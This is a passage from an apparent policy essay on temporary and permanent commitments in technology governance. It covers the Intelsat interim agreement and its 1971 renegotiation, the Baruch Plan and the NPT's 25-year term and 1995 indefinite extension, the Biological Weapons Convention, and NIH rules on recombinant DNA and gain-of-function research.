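With the votes in the last column, the United States could have got the 12.5 extra votes it needed from the newcomers alone, if they had seats on the committee and agreed with it. Europe would then have lost its joint veto. Europe therefore had more reason to want the interim terms replaced the longer they lasted and the more countries joined. In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously, so these figures describe what each side could have done in a dispute.

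### A duty to renegotiate, with no expiry date

Article IX of the interim agreement set a timetable for replacing it. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements within a year of the first global system starting work, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest. The United States then had three months to convene a conference, and the parties were to aim to have new terms in force by 1 January 1970. Article IX also required the permanent organisation to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. The organisation had to give all its members a say in general policy and safeguard the founders' investment.

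The interim committee had a part in designing its own successor. Two provisions reduced the risk that it would entrench itself. Its report had to represent all shades of opinion, and the decision belonged to a conference of governments rather than to the committee, where Comsat had a majority.

The default was more favourable to the United States, because under Article XV the interim agreement stayed in force until the permanent one replaced it. The treaty set no time limit on the interim terms, and the date in Article IX was only a target, although Schwartz (1986), in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, describes them as limited to five years. Just before the conference, COMSAT (1969) pointed out in a draft for the American delegation that the interim agreement did not specify when the new arrangements would count as being in force. Governments that wanted change therefore had to agree on both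 the new terms and how many countries would have to approve them.

The committee reported in December 1968. Richardson opened the conference in Washington on 24 February 1969 by calling its goals "essentially simple" (*Welcoming Remarks*, 1969). Reaching agreement took 27 months. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for most of that time and chaired the conference, describes the negotiations in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). The delegation's first head had hoped to finish in a single meeting, and President Nixon had expected a result by the end of 1969. The breakthrough came in 1970, when Japan and Australia put together a compromise. A working group turned it into a draft, and a final conference agreed the text in May 1971.

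The new agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1971. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), it could take effect only if two-thirds of the states in the interim agreement approved it and those states held at least two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so nothing could replace the interim terms without its consent. The new agreement also had to enter into force within eighteen months, by 20 February 1973. It did so on 12 February, eight days before the deadline. If approvals had come in a little more slowly, the interim agreement would have continued and the negotiators would have had to find another way to replace it.

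The interim agreement took six months to negotiate, counting from the Rome meeting, and the permanent agreement took 27 months. This fits the finding of Bearce and colleagues that open-ended agreements take longer to negotiate. But the 1964 list included nineteen countries, and Intelsat had nearly seventy members when the second round began, so the larger number of parties may explain much of the difference.

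### Who gained from the delay

The interim terms ran just over three years past their target date, and during that time Comsat kept its majority and continued to manage the system. COMSAT lists four launches of Intelsat IV, a new generation of satellites, in 1971 and 1972. The delay also postponed Comsat's departure as manager. The permanent agreement gave it a six-year contract starting when the agreement entered into force, so it stayed until February 1979. If the same terms had taken effect on the target date, the contract would have ended at the end of 1975.

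American proposals for the permanent arrangements would have preserved much of this position. According to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a briefing paper for the American side, the United States suggested in October 1967 that Comsat should continue as manager "at least for the present". A governing body of about the same size would replace the interim committee, and an annual assembly of members would have a minor role. The longer an incumbent runs a system competently, the more evidence it can offer for keeping the existing methods, and Comsat's record was used in this way. One paper in *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) argued that Intelsat could keep doing business through agents such as Comsat because this had worked under the interim terms, including for the Intelsat IV contract.

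It is unclear whether the United States stalled on purpose. Forethought reports that in 1964 American negotiators wanted the interim period to last as long as possible, to make the most of their technological monopoly. Washburn recalled no deliberate delay, though as an American negotiator he had little reason to mention one. He attributed the slow progress to real disagreements, with weeks of argument over Comsat's role and over whether countries could set up regional systems. The United States did not need to stall, because under the treaty's default it lost nothing while others argued.

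Delay did hurt the United States politically. Membership rose from 69 to 79 during the talks, and most members wanted a properly international organisation. The cap on newcomers' quotas protected the American majority on the committee, but delay still put at risk the goodwill that the United States had hoped to win by helping to found Intelsat. The satellite system also needed ground stations, which other countries had to build or permit. Members could leave on three months' notice, although a country that left still owed money for contracts already signed and had no comparable system to join.

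### What the permanent agreement changed

The 1971 text altered most of the arrangements that had favoured the United States.

| Subject | Interim agreement (1964) | Permanent agreement (1971) |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of votes | Quotas listed in an annex, reduced as members joined | Shares that follow each member's use of the system |
| US vote | 61.0% at first, with a floor of 50.6% | No more than 40% on the board, whatever its use |
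| Votes the US needed from others on major decisions | 12.5%, or 8.5% for some after 60 days | About 26.7%, from at least three other governors |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat for six years, then Intelsat's own executive |
| Separate satellite systems | A preamble in favour of a single global system | Consultation, followed by a recommendation |
| Duration | Until permanent arrangements took effect | No end date |

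The cap left the United States with a partial veto. Major decisions normally needed two-thirds of the votes on the new board of governors, so a member with 40% could block one alone. But the board could also pass a measure if all but three of its governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could overrule the United States, so it needed three others to be sure of blocking a measure.

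The agreement also created an assembly in which each state had one vote. Groups of at least five small users from the same region could claim a seat on the board however little they used the system, but only five seats could be filled this way. The countries that the United States had kept out of the talks in 1964 gained most from these provisions.

The permanent agreement set out a staged handover from Comsat and, unlike the interim agreement, a firm date for the end of Comsat's role. The board had to begin a study of permanent management within a year and report within four, after consulting at least three management consulting firms from different parts of the world. The assembly had five years to adopt a structure. Intelsat's own director general was to take office by the end of 1976, and Comsat would work under his supervision until its contract ended. Comsat could still compete for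 work afterwards, because the director general had to contract out technical tasks as far as practicable. Washburn told the COMSAT History Project that Comsat's chairman during the talks, James McCormick, nevertheless seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat.

The other major dispute was over satellite systems separate from Intelsat. The interim agreement did not expressly ban them. According to Schwartz, the 1964 negotiators got past the question with the preamble's wording, spoken assurances that members would use only Intelsat, and the prospect of reopening the issue later. In 1969 the United States wanted members to promise not to use any other system for international public services. A group led by France wanted to allow regional systems. Under the compromise, Article XIV(d), a member planning such a system had to consult Intelsat's assembly, which would judge whether it was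 technically compatible and whether it would do Intelsat "significant economic harm". The assembly's finding was only a recommendation, and members who ignored it faced no penalty.

### What the early years had already settled

Nobody renegotiated the choice of a geostationary orbit. A geostationary satellite circles about 22,300 miles above the equator in step with the Earth's rotation, so it appears fixed in the sky. The alternative in the early 1960s was a fleet of twenty to fifty satellites in lower orbits, which ground stations would have had to track across the sky. AT&T had been developing such a system, and the technology was further advanced. The greater distance to a geostationary satellite was also a drawback for telephone calls. A signal travels some 44,600 miles up and down, which takes about 0.24 seconds, so a caller waits nearly half a second longer for a reply. The COMSAT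 History Project's *Leonard Jaffe* records such doubts about the orbit, along with NASA's belief that it would be neater and cheaper if it worked.

The interim agreement proposed a synchronous satellite for the trial phase and left later types open, but Comsat had ordered the first one before anyone signed. The other members agreed to pay their share of what Comsat had spent and to recognise its existing contracts. That satellite, Early Bird, went up in 1965 and was a success, and by 1969 Intelsat had satellites over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. The permanent agreement tasked Intelsat with carrying forward the system "as established" under the interim terms. By then the members had a working network and a treaty duty to protect their investment in it.

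This was path dependence, but probably not the avoidable kind of error that Liebowitz and Margolis count as a failure, since neither side in the talks of 1969 to 1971 seems to have wanted to go back to lower orbits. The United States had pushed for geostationary orbit, but that choice weakened its own argument for a single system and made it easier for other countries to leave. A fleet of low satellites would have needed many countries to share the expense and coordinate their schedules, whereas three geostationary satellites could cover the globe. Schwartz observes that Early Bird's success may have removed the technical case for a single system and left only an economic one.

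Contracts are harder to judge. The interim agreement required the best equipment at the best price, and when bids were comparable it spread the work among members roughly in proportion to their quotas. This favoured American companies, since the United States had the largest quota. Schwartz reports that supporters of regional systems complained that Intelsat awarded too few contracts outside the United States, but he gives no figures. Under the permanent agreement, Intelsat was to choose between comparable bids so as to encourage worldwide competition, without regard to quotas. Members could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts royalty-free for work on Intelsat's own equipment. These rules should have helped other countries' companies catch up, but checking whether they did would require data on who won the contracts before and after 1973.

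The interim agreement did not share rocket technology, and the American advantage in rockets lasted longer. France and Germany needed an American rocket to launch their regional satellite in 1974, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. A US State Department document from around the end of the talks limits an American assurance on launching European satellites to cases where Intelsat had made no negative finding. Such a finding was only a recommendation under the treaty, but it could leave a European satellite without an assured launch. Europe had therefore won the legal right to a separate system several years before it could launch one itself.

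### From 1973 to privatisation

The permanent agreement had no expiry date, but the organisation continued to change under it. By 1986, according to Schwartz, Intelsat had considered six separate international systems, including European and Arab ones, and had found that none would do it significant harm.

The United States then changed its position. American companies applied to run their own international satellites, and in November 1984 President Reagan decided that the national interest required systems separate from Intelsat. The following July the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, conditionally approved some of the applications. Washburn said a few weeks later that the United States could go ahead even if Intelsat's members objected, because the findings were only recommendations. American negotiators had resisted this freedom in 1969, but it later served American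 companies as well as European governments. Koremenos attributes fixed terms in treaties to uncertainty, and the same uncertainty surrounded this clause of a permanent treaty.

Another clause required Intelsat to charge all its members the same rate for the same type of service, which gave small users access at the price large ones paid. Forethought explains how this became a problem once competitors appeared, including fibre-optic cables, which first crossed the Atlantic in 1988. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and the rule obliged it to make the same cuts in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Rich countries lost interest in supporting the organisation, and the end of the Cold War removed the original American motive. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

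### Was it a success for temporary commitments?

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country can promise to renegotiate and then accept worse terms. Under the interim agreement, the United States could have kept more than half of the votes however many countries joined, but it accepted a cap of 40%. Article IX also required a report and a conference on a set schedule, so the other members did not have to persuade the United States to hold one.

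The conditions were unusually favourable, however. Both sides had expected the American lead to shrink, and Washburn recalled that Comsat's managers regarded a more international organisation as inevitable. They knew that other countries' use of the system would grow faster than American use. By 1971 the United States also had the geostationary system with global coverage that it had wanted most from the early years. It valued the influence it was giving up less than that system, and it had already made the organisation's main technical choice.

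The interim agreement would not have forced this result on an unwilling United States. A leading country that expected its advantage to grow could have signed the same terms, attended the conference and refused every proposal, while the default kept it in charge. Its partners would have been promised a negotiation they had no way to complete. A fixed expiry date would have given them more leverage but also endangered a working satellite network that all of them used.

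The renegotiation also dealt only with matters that a new text could change, such as votes, management and permission to compete. Nobody wanted a different orbit, so the Intelsat case does not show whether an interim agreement would let members reverse a technical choice they regretted. Some of the flexibility that followed came from the permanent agreement, which contained the shares that changed with use, the dated handover from Comsat and the procedure for separate systems. That agreement lasted 28 years, more than three times as long as the interim one.

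## Nuclear weapons: the staged plan of 1946 and the 25-year treaty of 1968

In Intelsat, the United States gave up votes and a management contract. In 1946 it had offered to give up the atomic bomb, which no other country had, under a staged plan that never took effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 instead let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and barred all other members from acquiring any. After the treaty had run for 25 years, its members had to decide how long it should last.

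### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and told it to proceed by separate stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. Stalin had agreed to its creation the month before, so both sides had accepted stages in principle, but they had not agreed on the order.

The American proposal grew out of the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Under its plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. It would spread these plants across several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the system collapsed. The United States would release its secrets at four or more points.

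Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once a system of control was in "effective operation". Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The authority's charter would either fix the stages or set rules for moving from one to the next. Baruch did not say how many stages there would be, how long they would last or who would decide that one was complete.

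| Point in the process | What other countries would give up | What the United States would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Nothing yet | Enough information to explain its proposals |
| Authority created | Information on their uranium and thorium; free access for inspectors | The same, plus the further information the authority needed to work |
| Successive stages | National control of dangerous plants | National control of its own plants, as each stage required |
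| Control fully working | Nothing further | Its bombs and the remaining know-how for producing atomic energy |

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan that October as a device for keeping the American monopoly, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, made much the same complaint. He observed that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted information on both before deciding whether to continue. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could leave partway through the process, having given up very little.

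### Reversing the order

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered Baruch five days later with a draft treaty that put disarmament first. All countries would renounce atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Within six months, they would pass laws to punish violators. International control would come after the ban, to enforce it.

Gromyko's order moved the risk from the Soviet Union to the United States, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a completed agreement would be worth 10 to each country. If the Soviet Union would lose 5 by revealing its mines and plants only to see the United States back out, it should accept Baruch's order only if it puts the chance of American completion above one in three (5/15). If the United States would lose 30 by destroying its bombs while the Soviet Union secretly built some, it should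 accept Gromyko's order only if it puts the chance of Soviet compliance above 75% (30/40). In 1946 neither government trusted the other that much.

Smaller steps can sometimes solve a problem like this by limiting what each side risks at once, but some of these steps could not be undone. A government that had disclosed where its uranium was could not take that information back, while the United States could have rebuilt its bombs from the knowledge it kept. An arrangement can therefore be formally reversible at every stage and still expose one party to a permanent loss in the first stage.

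Negotiators looked for a middle way. The State Department's plan of December 1945 had allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed inspecting all existing plants that made nuclear fuel as soon as a treaty took effect. It also accepted amendments to set up the control agency first and to inspect mines at the same time as plants. The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) records Gromyko's complaint that the Americans refused even to discuss dates and said the stages could be settled later. He asked whether raw materials were more dangerous than the atomic bomb. His account is partisan, but Baruch's speech does not set a timetable, and a country asked to make the first concession had good reason to want one.

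In December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

Better staging would probably not have saved the 1946 plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, including Soviet hostility to foreign inspectors and the American belief that the bomb was needed to defend Europe. Stalin had started a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The order of the stages turned this mistrust into a dispute that no drafting could settle. Each side could argue, with some justification, that its own sequence was reasonable and the other's was a trap. Meanwhile, both countries continued their weapons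 programmes, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

### Why the NPT had a 25-year term

By the mid-1960s five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop others from doing so. Their identical drafts of August 1967 proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy, West Germany and other countries with growing nuclear industries objected to renouncing nuclear weapons permanently without knowing whether inspections would hamper their civilian reactors, whether their allies would keep protecting them, or whether the nuclear powers would ever disarm. These doubts closely fit Koremenos's explanation that countries give treaties fixed terms in response to uncertainty.

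The superpowers gave way on duration and accepted a 25-year term. The non-nuclear members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and under Article VI every member agreed to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970, so its term ran to 1995.

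Article X.2 required a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". These options would have left the members in very different positions:

| Option | What would follow | Bargaining power left to non-nuclear members |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | No further decision on duration | Reviews, and the right to withdraw |
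| One fixed period | The treaty would end when the period did, unless members agreed on something new | A strong threat, but with a real risk of losing the treaty |
| A series of fixed periods | A further term after each one, perhaps subject to a vote | A recurring date for bargaining, if renewal required a decision |

The decision on extending the treaty needed a majority of all the parties, so an absent government in effect counted against every option. It would bind every party without new ratifications, and the nuclear powers could not veto it, whereas the Intelsat members needed American consent. But Article X.2 did not say what would happen if no option won a majority. The conference also could not add legal conditions, because amending the treaty required the approval of all its nuclear-weapon states. The non-nuclear members could therefore obtain only political promises in return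 for an extension.

### The bargain of 1995

Most members were still undecided about extending the treaty in the early 1990s, according to Selezneva (2025), in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*. Planners expected about 170 countries to attend the extension conference and estimated that an option would need at least 86 votes to pass. Selezneva thinks the prospect of a treaty banning nuclear tests did much to win non-nuclear countries' support for indefinite extension.

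The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995. Canada gathered more than a hundred sponsors for indefinite extension. A group of non-aligned countries proposed rolling 25-year periods, and Mexico wanted indefinite extension with recommendations on disarmament. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation that followed the talks, reports that delegates argued until 10 May over whether a vote should be open or secret.

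On 11 May 1995, the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, observed that a majority clearly existed for extending the treaty indefinitely. He asked whether anyone objected to adopting the decisions together, and nobody did. Under the text published by the United Nations (1995), the treaty shall continue indefinitely "as a majority exists" for that outcome. This wording allowed governments that disliked permanence to let the decision pass without endorsing it.

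Supporters of the extension could have won a vote, but they had reason to avoid one because a recorded minority could have treated the result as forced on it. The Acronym Institute also judged that, without the rest of the package, the legal decision might soon have lost political support. The package included principles and objectives on disarmament and a stronger review process. It was accompanied by a resolution on the Middle East, because the Arab states, led by Egypt, had made their agreement depend on progress over Israel's nuclear weapons. The extension did not legally depend on any of these promises.

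| Promise made in 1995 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996 | Opened for signature in 1996, but still not in force |
| Negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons | No treaty |
| Pursue systematic reductions in nuclear weapons | Large American and Russian cuts, but the last treaty limiting their arsenals has expired |
| Work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No such zone |
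| Hold stronger reviews every five years | Conferences still meet, but the last three agreed no final document |

### A successful trial or a surrender of leverage?

Supporters of the extension could point to the treaty's record during the trial period. South Africa had dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991, France and China had joined in 1992, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on their territory. Far fewer countries had nuclear weapons than people had feared in the 1960s. On this reading, members agreed to make the treaty permanent because they had seen it work.

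The 25-year trial did not show clearly how well the treaty worked, because alliances, expense and domestic politics also kept countries from building bombs, and nobody could separate their effects from the treaty's. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty. That failure led to tougher inspection rules, which governments began to adopt in 1997. Governments could therefore still correct how the treaty was enforced after they had removed its expiry date.

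The opposing view is that the non-nuclear countries gave up their leverage. They had already kept their side of the bargain, while the nuclear powers had promised only to negotiate. An approaching deadline gave the nuclear powers a reason to make concessions. The test ban, the only promise of 1995 with a firm date, led to a signed treaty on time. Progress on the other promises was much weaker once the deadline had passed.

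Both readings can be right, because they concern different halves of the bargain. The 25-year trial gave members good evidence that the treaty helped to prevent the spread of weapons, but rather poor evidence that it would lead to disarmament. By making the whole treaty permanent, they secured its limits on the spread of weapons but lost a means of pressing for disarmament.

It is doubtful how much that leverage was worth. Non-nuclear countries could have alarmed the nuclear powers by threatening to let the treaty lapse, but a lapse would also have freed their own neighbours to build bombs. Many of them had more to fear from those neighbours than from slow disarmament. The recurring date would still have had some value. Under rolling 25-year terms, the next decision would have come in 2020, and governments could have used it to demand an account of what had happened to the promises of 1995.

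### After permanence

Frustration with slow disarmament instead led to a separate treaty. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession and took effect in 2021. No nuclear-armed country has joined. The treaty lets such countries choose the order of steps, which was in dispute in 1946. They may destroy their weapons and then join, or join and then destroy them under an agreed timetable. The treaty also has unlimited duration, as even governments that had seen permanence protect the nuclear powers wanted a ban they believed in to be permanent.

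The 2026 NPT review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of language condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The five recognised nuclear powers, though divided on much else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. In a companion article, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) describes strong rhetorical support for the treaty but weak follow-through.

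Under a review clause, the treaty stayed in force among its 191 members after the review conference failed, so the nuclear powers could concede very little without risking it. An expiry date would not necessarily have ended the treaty in 2026. Review conferences work by consensus, so one or two governments can prevent a result, but Article X.2 required only a majority for an extension, so a quarrel between the United States and Iran could not have blocked one by itself.

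### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, four years after the NPT, and had unlimited duration from the start. Permanence was easier to accept because no member could keep germ weapons, so nobody had to worry about locking in another country's privilege. The United States had already renounced its own germ weapons in 1969, and many officers doubted their military usefulness.

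The convention had no inspection system. The Soviet Union, one of the three countries that held the treaty documents, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the violation only in 1992. Even if the convention had expired every ten years unless renewed, members would have had no way to find out whether it was working. In terms of the earlier formula, the chance of noticing an error was close to zero, so the chance of correcting one was also close to zero.

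An expiry date might later have helped the Biological Weapons Convention. Its members spent years negotiating a verification system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the convention continued without one. A deadline like the nuclear treaty's in 1995 would have given the other members something to bargain with, at the risk of losing the ban itself. That risk looks too high, because the ban has value as a statement that no government may openly prepare for germ warfare.

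A permanent treaty can also keep negotiations going. Article IX of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention committed members to continue talks on chemical weapons, and 21 years later, in 1993, governments signed a convention banning those too, with inspections. Article VI of the NPT contains a similar promise about nuclear weapons, but the countries that would have to disarm regard them as far more valuable than chemical weapons.

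### Scarce material and time for review

The NPT's members could risk a 25-year trial because nuclear weapons spread slowly. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the fissile materials whose atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only about 0.71% of natural uranium is the isotope that a uranium bomb requires, and it is hard to separate because it is chemically identical to the rest. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of that isotope as roughly enough for a first bomb. Producing that much would take about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium if a plant recovered every atom, and real plants need considerably more. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a country must make it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

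Secrecy about the bomb's design did much less to slow its spread. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in translation. The Soviet Union still took four more years to reach its first test. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

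Baruch called control of raw materials a keystone of his plan. He estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to produce a bomb, but one that seized a working plant could do it within 12 months. Other countries' warning time therefore depended on who held the plants and the material, and a control system that spread plants around the world could shorten it.

American officials also overestimated how much uranium scarcity would slow the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviets lacked enough good uranium and could not quickly exploit poor ore. Many officials therefore expected the American monopoly to last years longer than it did, which reduced their interest in a compromise. Scarcity gives governments time to review an arrangement only if they know roughly how much time they have.

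Fissile material also makes reversal easier, because inspectors can weigh it, seal it and compare it with a plant's records. When South Africa gave up its bombs, it could provide an account of the material for others to check, although its scientists still knew how to make more. Advanced computer chips may offer a similar way to limit AI, but once a trained model is published, people can copy it without using up any scarce material.

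## Genetic engineering: research pauses and rules that were loosened

Inspectors cannot control genetic engineering by weighing what each laboratory holds, as they can with enriched uranium, because a laboratory can grow billions of altered bacteria overnight from a single cell. American officials instead attached safety rules to research grants. The rules were strict in 1976, and officials relaxed them many times over the next six years. Since 2014 officials have also used grants to restrict research that could make dangerous germs worse, but scientists have agreed far less about these restrictions than about the earlier rules.

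### From a voluntary pause to Asilomar

In recombinant DNA research, scientists join pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, they learned to insert such DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the DNA each time it divides. Relatives of the laboratory strain live in the human gut, and some researchers worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread genes for toxins, drug resistance or cancer.

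In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee had no power to enforce this pause, but researchers appear to have observed it. The committee also called for an international meeting, which took place on 24–27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*.

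About 140 people, most of them biologists, attended the Asilomar conference. They agreed that most of the work should resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. They expected to start with strict precautions and relax them as they learned more. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the technique had no practical application yet, though the organisers expected important ones. No company had a factory or a product to defend, so the technique was at the early stage when Collingridge thought a technology was easy to control but little was known about it.

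### Matching containment to risk

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines for genetic engineering research on 23 June 1976 that combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory bench, to P4, with airlocks and sealed cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* (K-12), to EK3, a weakened strain that had passed tests in animals or people.

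The required level depended mainly on where the DNA came from. DNA from a species close to humans was more likely to contain a virus that could infect them. For experiments with random fragments of an organism's DNA, the minimum levels included these:

| Source of the DNA put into *E. coli* | Minimum containment in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
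| Plants that make no toxin | P2 and EK1 |
| Mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Researchers working with primate DNA could therefore use a less secure laboratory if they used a weaker bacterium. An EK2 strain had to be weak enough that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. Ten litres of dense culture, the most that the guidelines normally allowed, might hold 10^13 cells. If all of it spilled, about 10^13 × 10^-8 = 100,000 cells could survive. If the building let out only one cell in a million, the expected number of survivors would fall to 0.1. This calculation assumes that the two barriers fail independently, which is reasonable here because a torn air filter does not make the bacteria hardier.

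The guidelines banned some experiments, including the deliberate release of altered organisms. They also banned giving germs resistance to useful drugs if the germs were not known to acquire it naturally. NIH said it would revise the guidelines often, but they had no expiry date, so the strict rules stayed in force unless people agreed on a revision.

### How NIH relaxed the rules

NIH substantially revised its guidelines in December 1978, exempting some classes of experiment and lowering the containment required for others. It then amended them about every three months, which did not require a legislative vote. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), an advisory committee discussed each proposal and any public comments in an open session, and the director of NIH made the final decision.

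Three kinds of evidence supported the changes. Specialists in gut infections met in 1977 and concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ, partly because it survives poorly in the human gut. Other studies suggested that bacteria and higher organisms might already exchange DNA in nature, which would make the new combinations less novel than people had feared. NIH scientists tested one feared accident directly. They inserted the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12, and mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected.

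The polyoma experiment covered one virus and one bacterial strain, K-12, so it supported relaxing the rules for that strain much better than for other hosts. NIH largely followed that distinction. In January 1980 it lowered physical containment for some K-12 experiments but not all. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 80% of all studies used K-12. The share moved to lower containment must have been smaller, since some K-12 work kept its old level.

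In 1981 David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. NIH kept them mandatory for the researchers it funded, but its April 1982 revision replaced the outright bans with case-by-case approval.

### Why revision was easy

Every step of revising the genetic engineering rules was easy. NIH could notice errors without waiting for an accident, because it paid for experiments to assess the risks. A laboratory that had built P3 rooms could move its work to P2 rooms at almost no cost. Agreement was easy to get because the researchers who had to follow the rules wanted looser ones.

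The work was also concentrated in fairly few laboratories that relied on public money. NIH (1976) announced that the guidelines applied to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors from the day of their release. Congress considered bills to cover private industry but passed none. Many companies submitted their plans to NIH voluntarily, probably because its approval reassured investors and neighbours.

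Both the evidence and the researchers' interests favored looser rules, so it is impossible to tell from this history which led NIH to relax them. Many of the people who judged the risks also stood to gain from the change. No known epidemic has come from recombinant K-12 in the fifty years since, which suggests that the relaxations were right for that strain. But this record does not show that NIH would have resisted the pressure if the evidence had been worse.

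### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind could make a pathogen (a disease-causing germ) spread more easily or do more harm. The dispute began in 2011, when two teams reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for projects likely to make influenza viruses, or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The government asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. They could still study and test natural strains if they did not expect to enhance them. Agencies could also exempt work that public health or national security urgently required. NIH used this exemption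 to let some projects resume, including efforts to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test treatments on them.

The pause had no end date. NIH lifted it in December 2017, 38 months after it began, once the health department had a replacement ready. Under the new process, if a project was likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, a panel of officials from several fields weighed its risks and benefits before NIH funded it, but few projects reached the panel.

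### The ban of 2025 and 2026

After the Covid pandemic, the Biden administration wrote a broader review policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities were especially anxious to see how NIH would apply it, because NIH funds most of the research it covered, according to COGR, an association of research institutions. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the Biden policy, which took them 441 days.

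The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban applies only if the work could also have serious consequences for society. An independent body must review borderline projects and confirm that they fall outside the ban. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the policy as the first explicit prohibition of this research. The policy's scope is new, but the 1976 guidelines had already banned some similar experiments, such as those on drug resistance.

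The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the review body. The policy allowed 90 days to set up the review body, a period that ended on 18 October 2026. One passage of the policy allowed 120 days for guidance to research institutions, and another allowed 180 days for agency guidance. In mid-November 2026 the paused projects were still waiting for NIH's requirements, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes. When officials miss a deadline, the suspension therefore lasts longer and researchers have to keep waiting.

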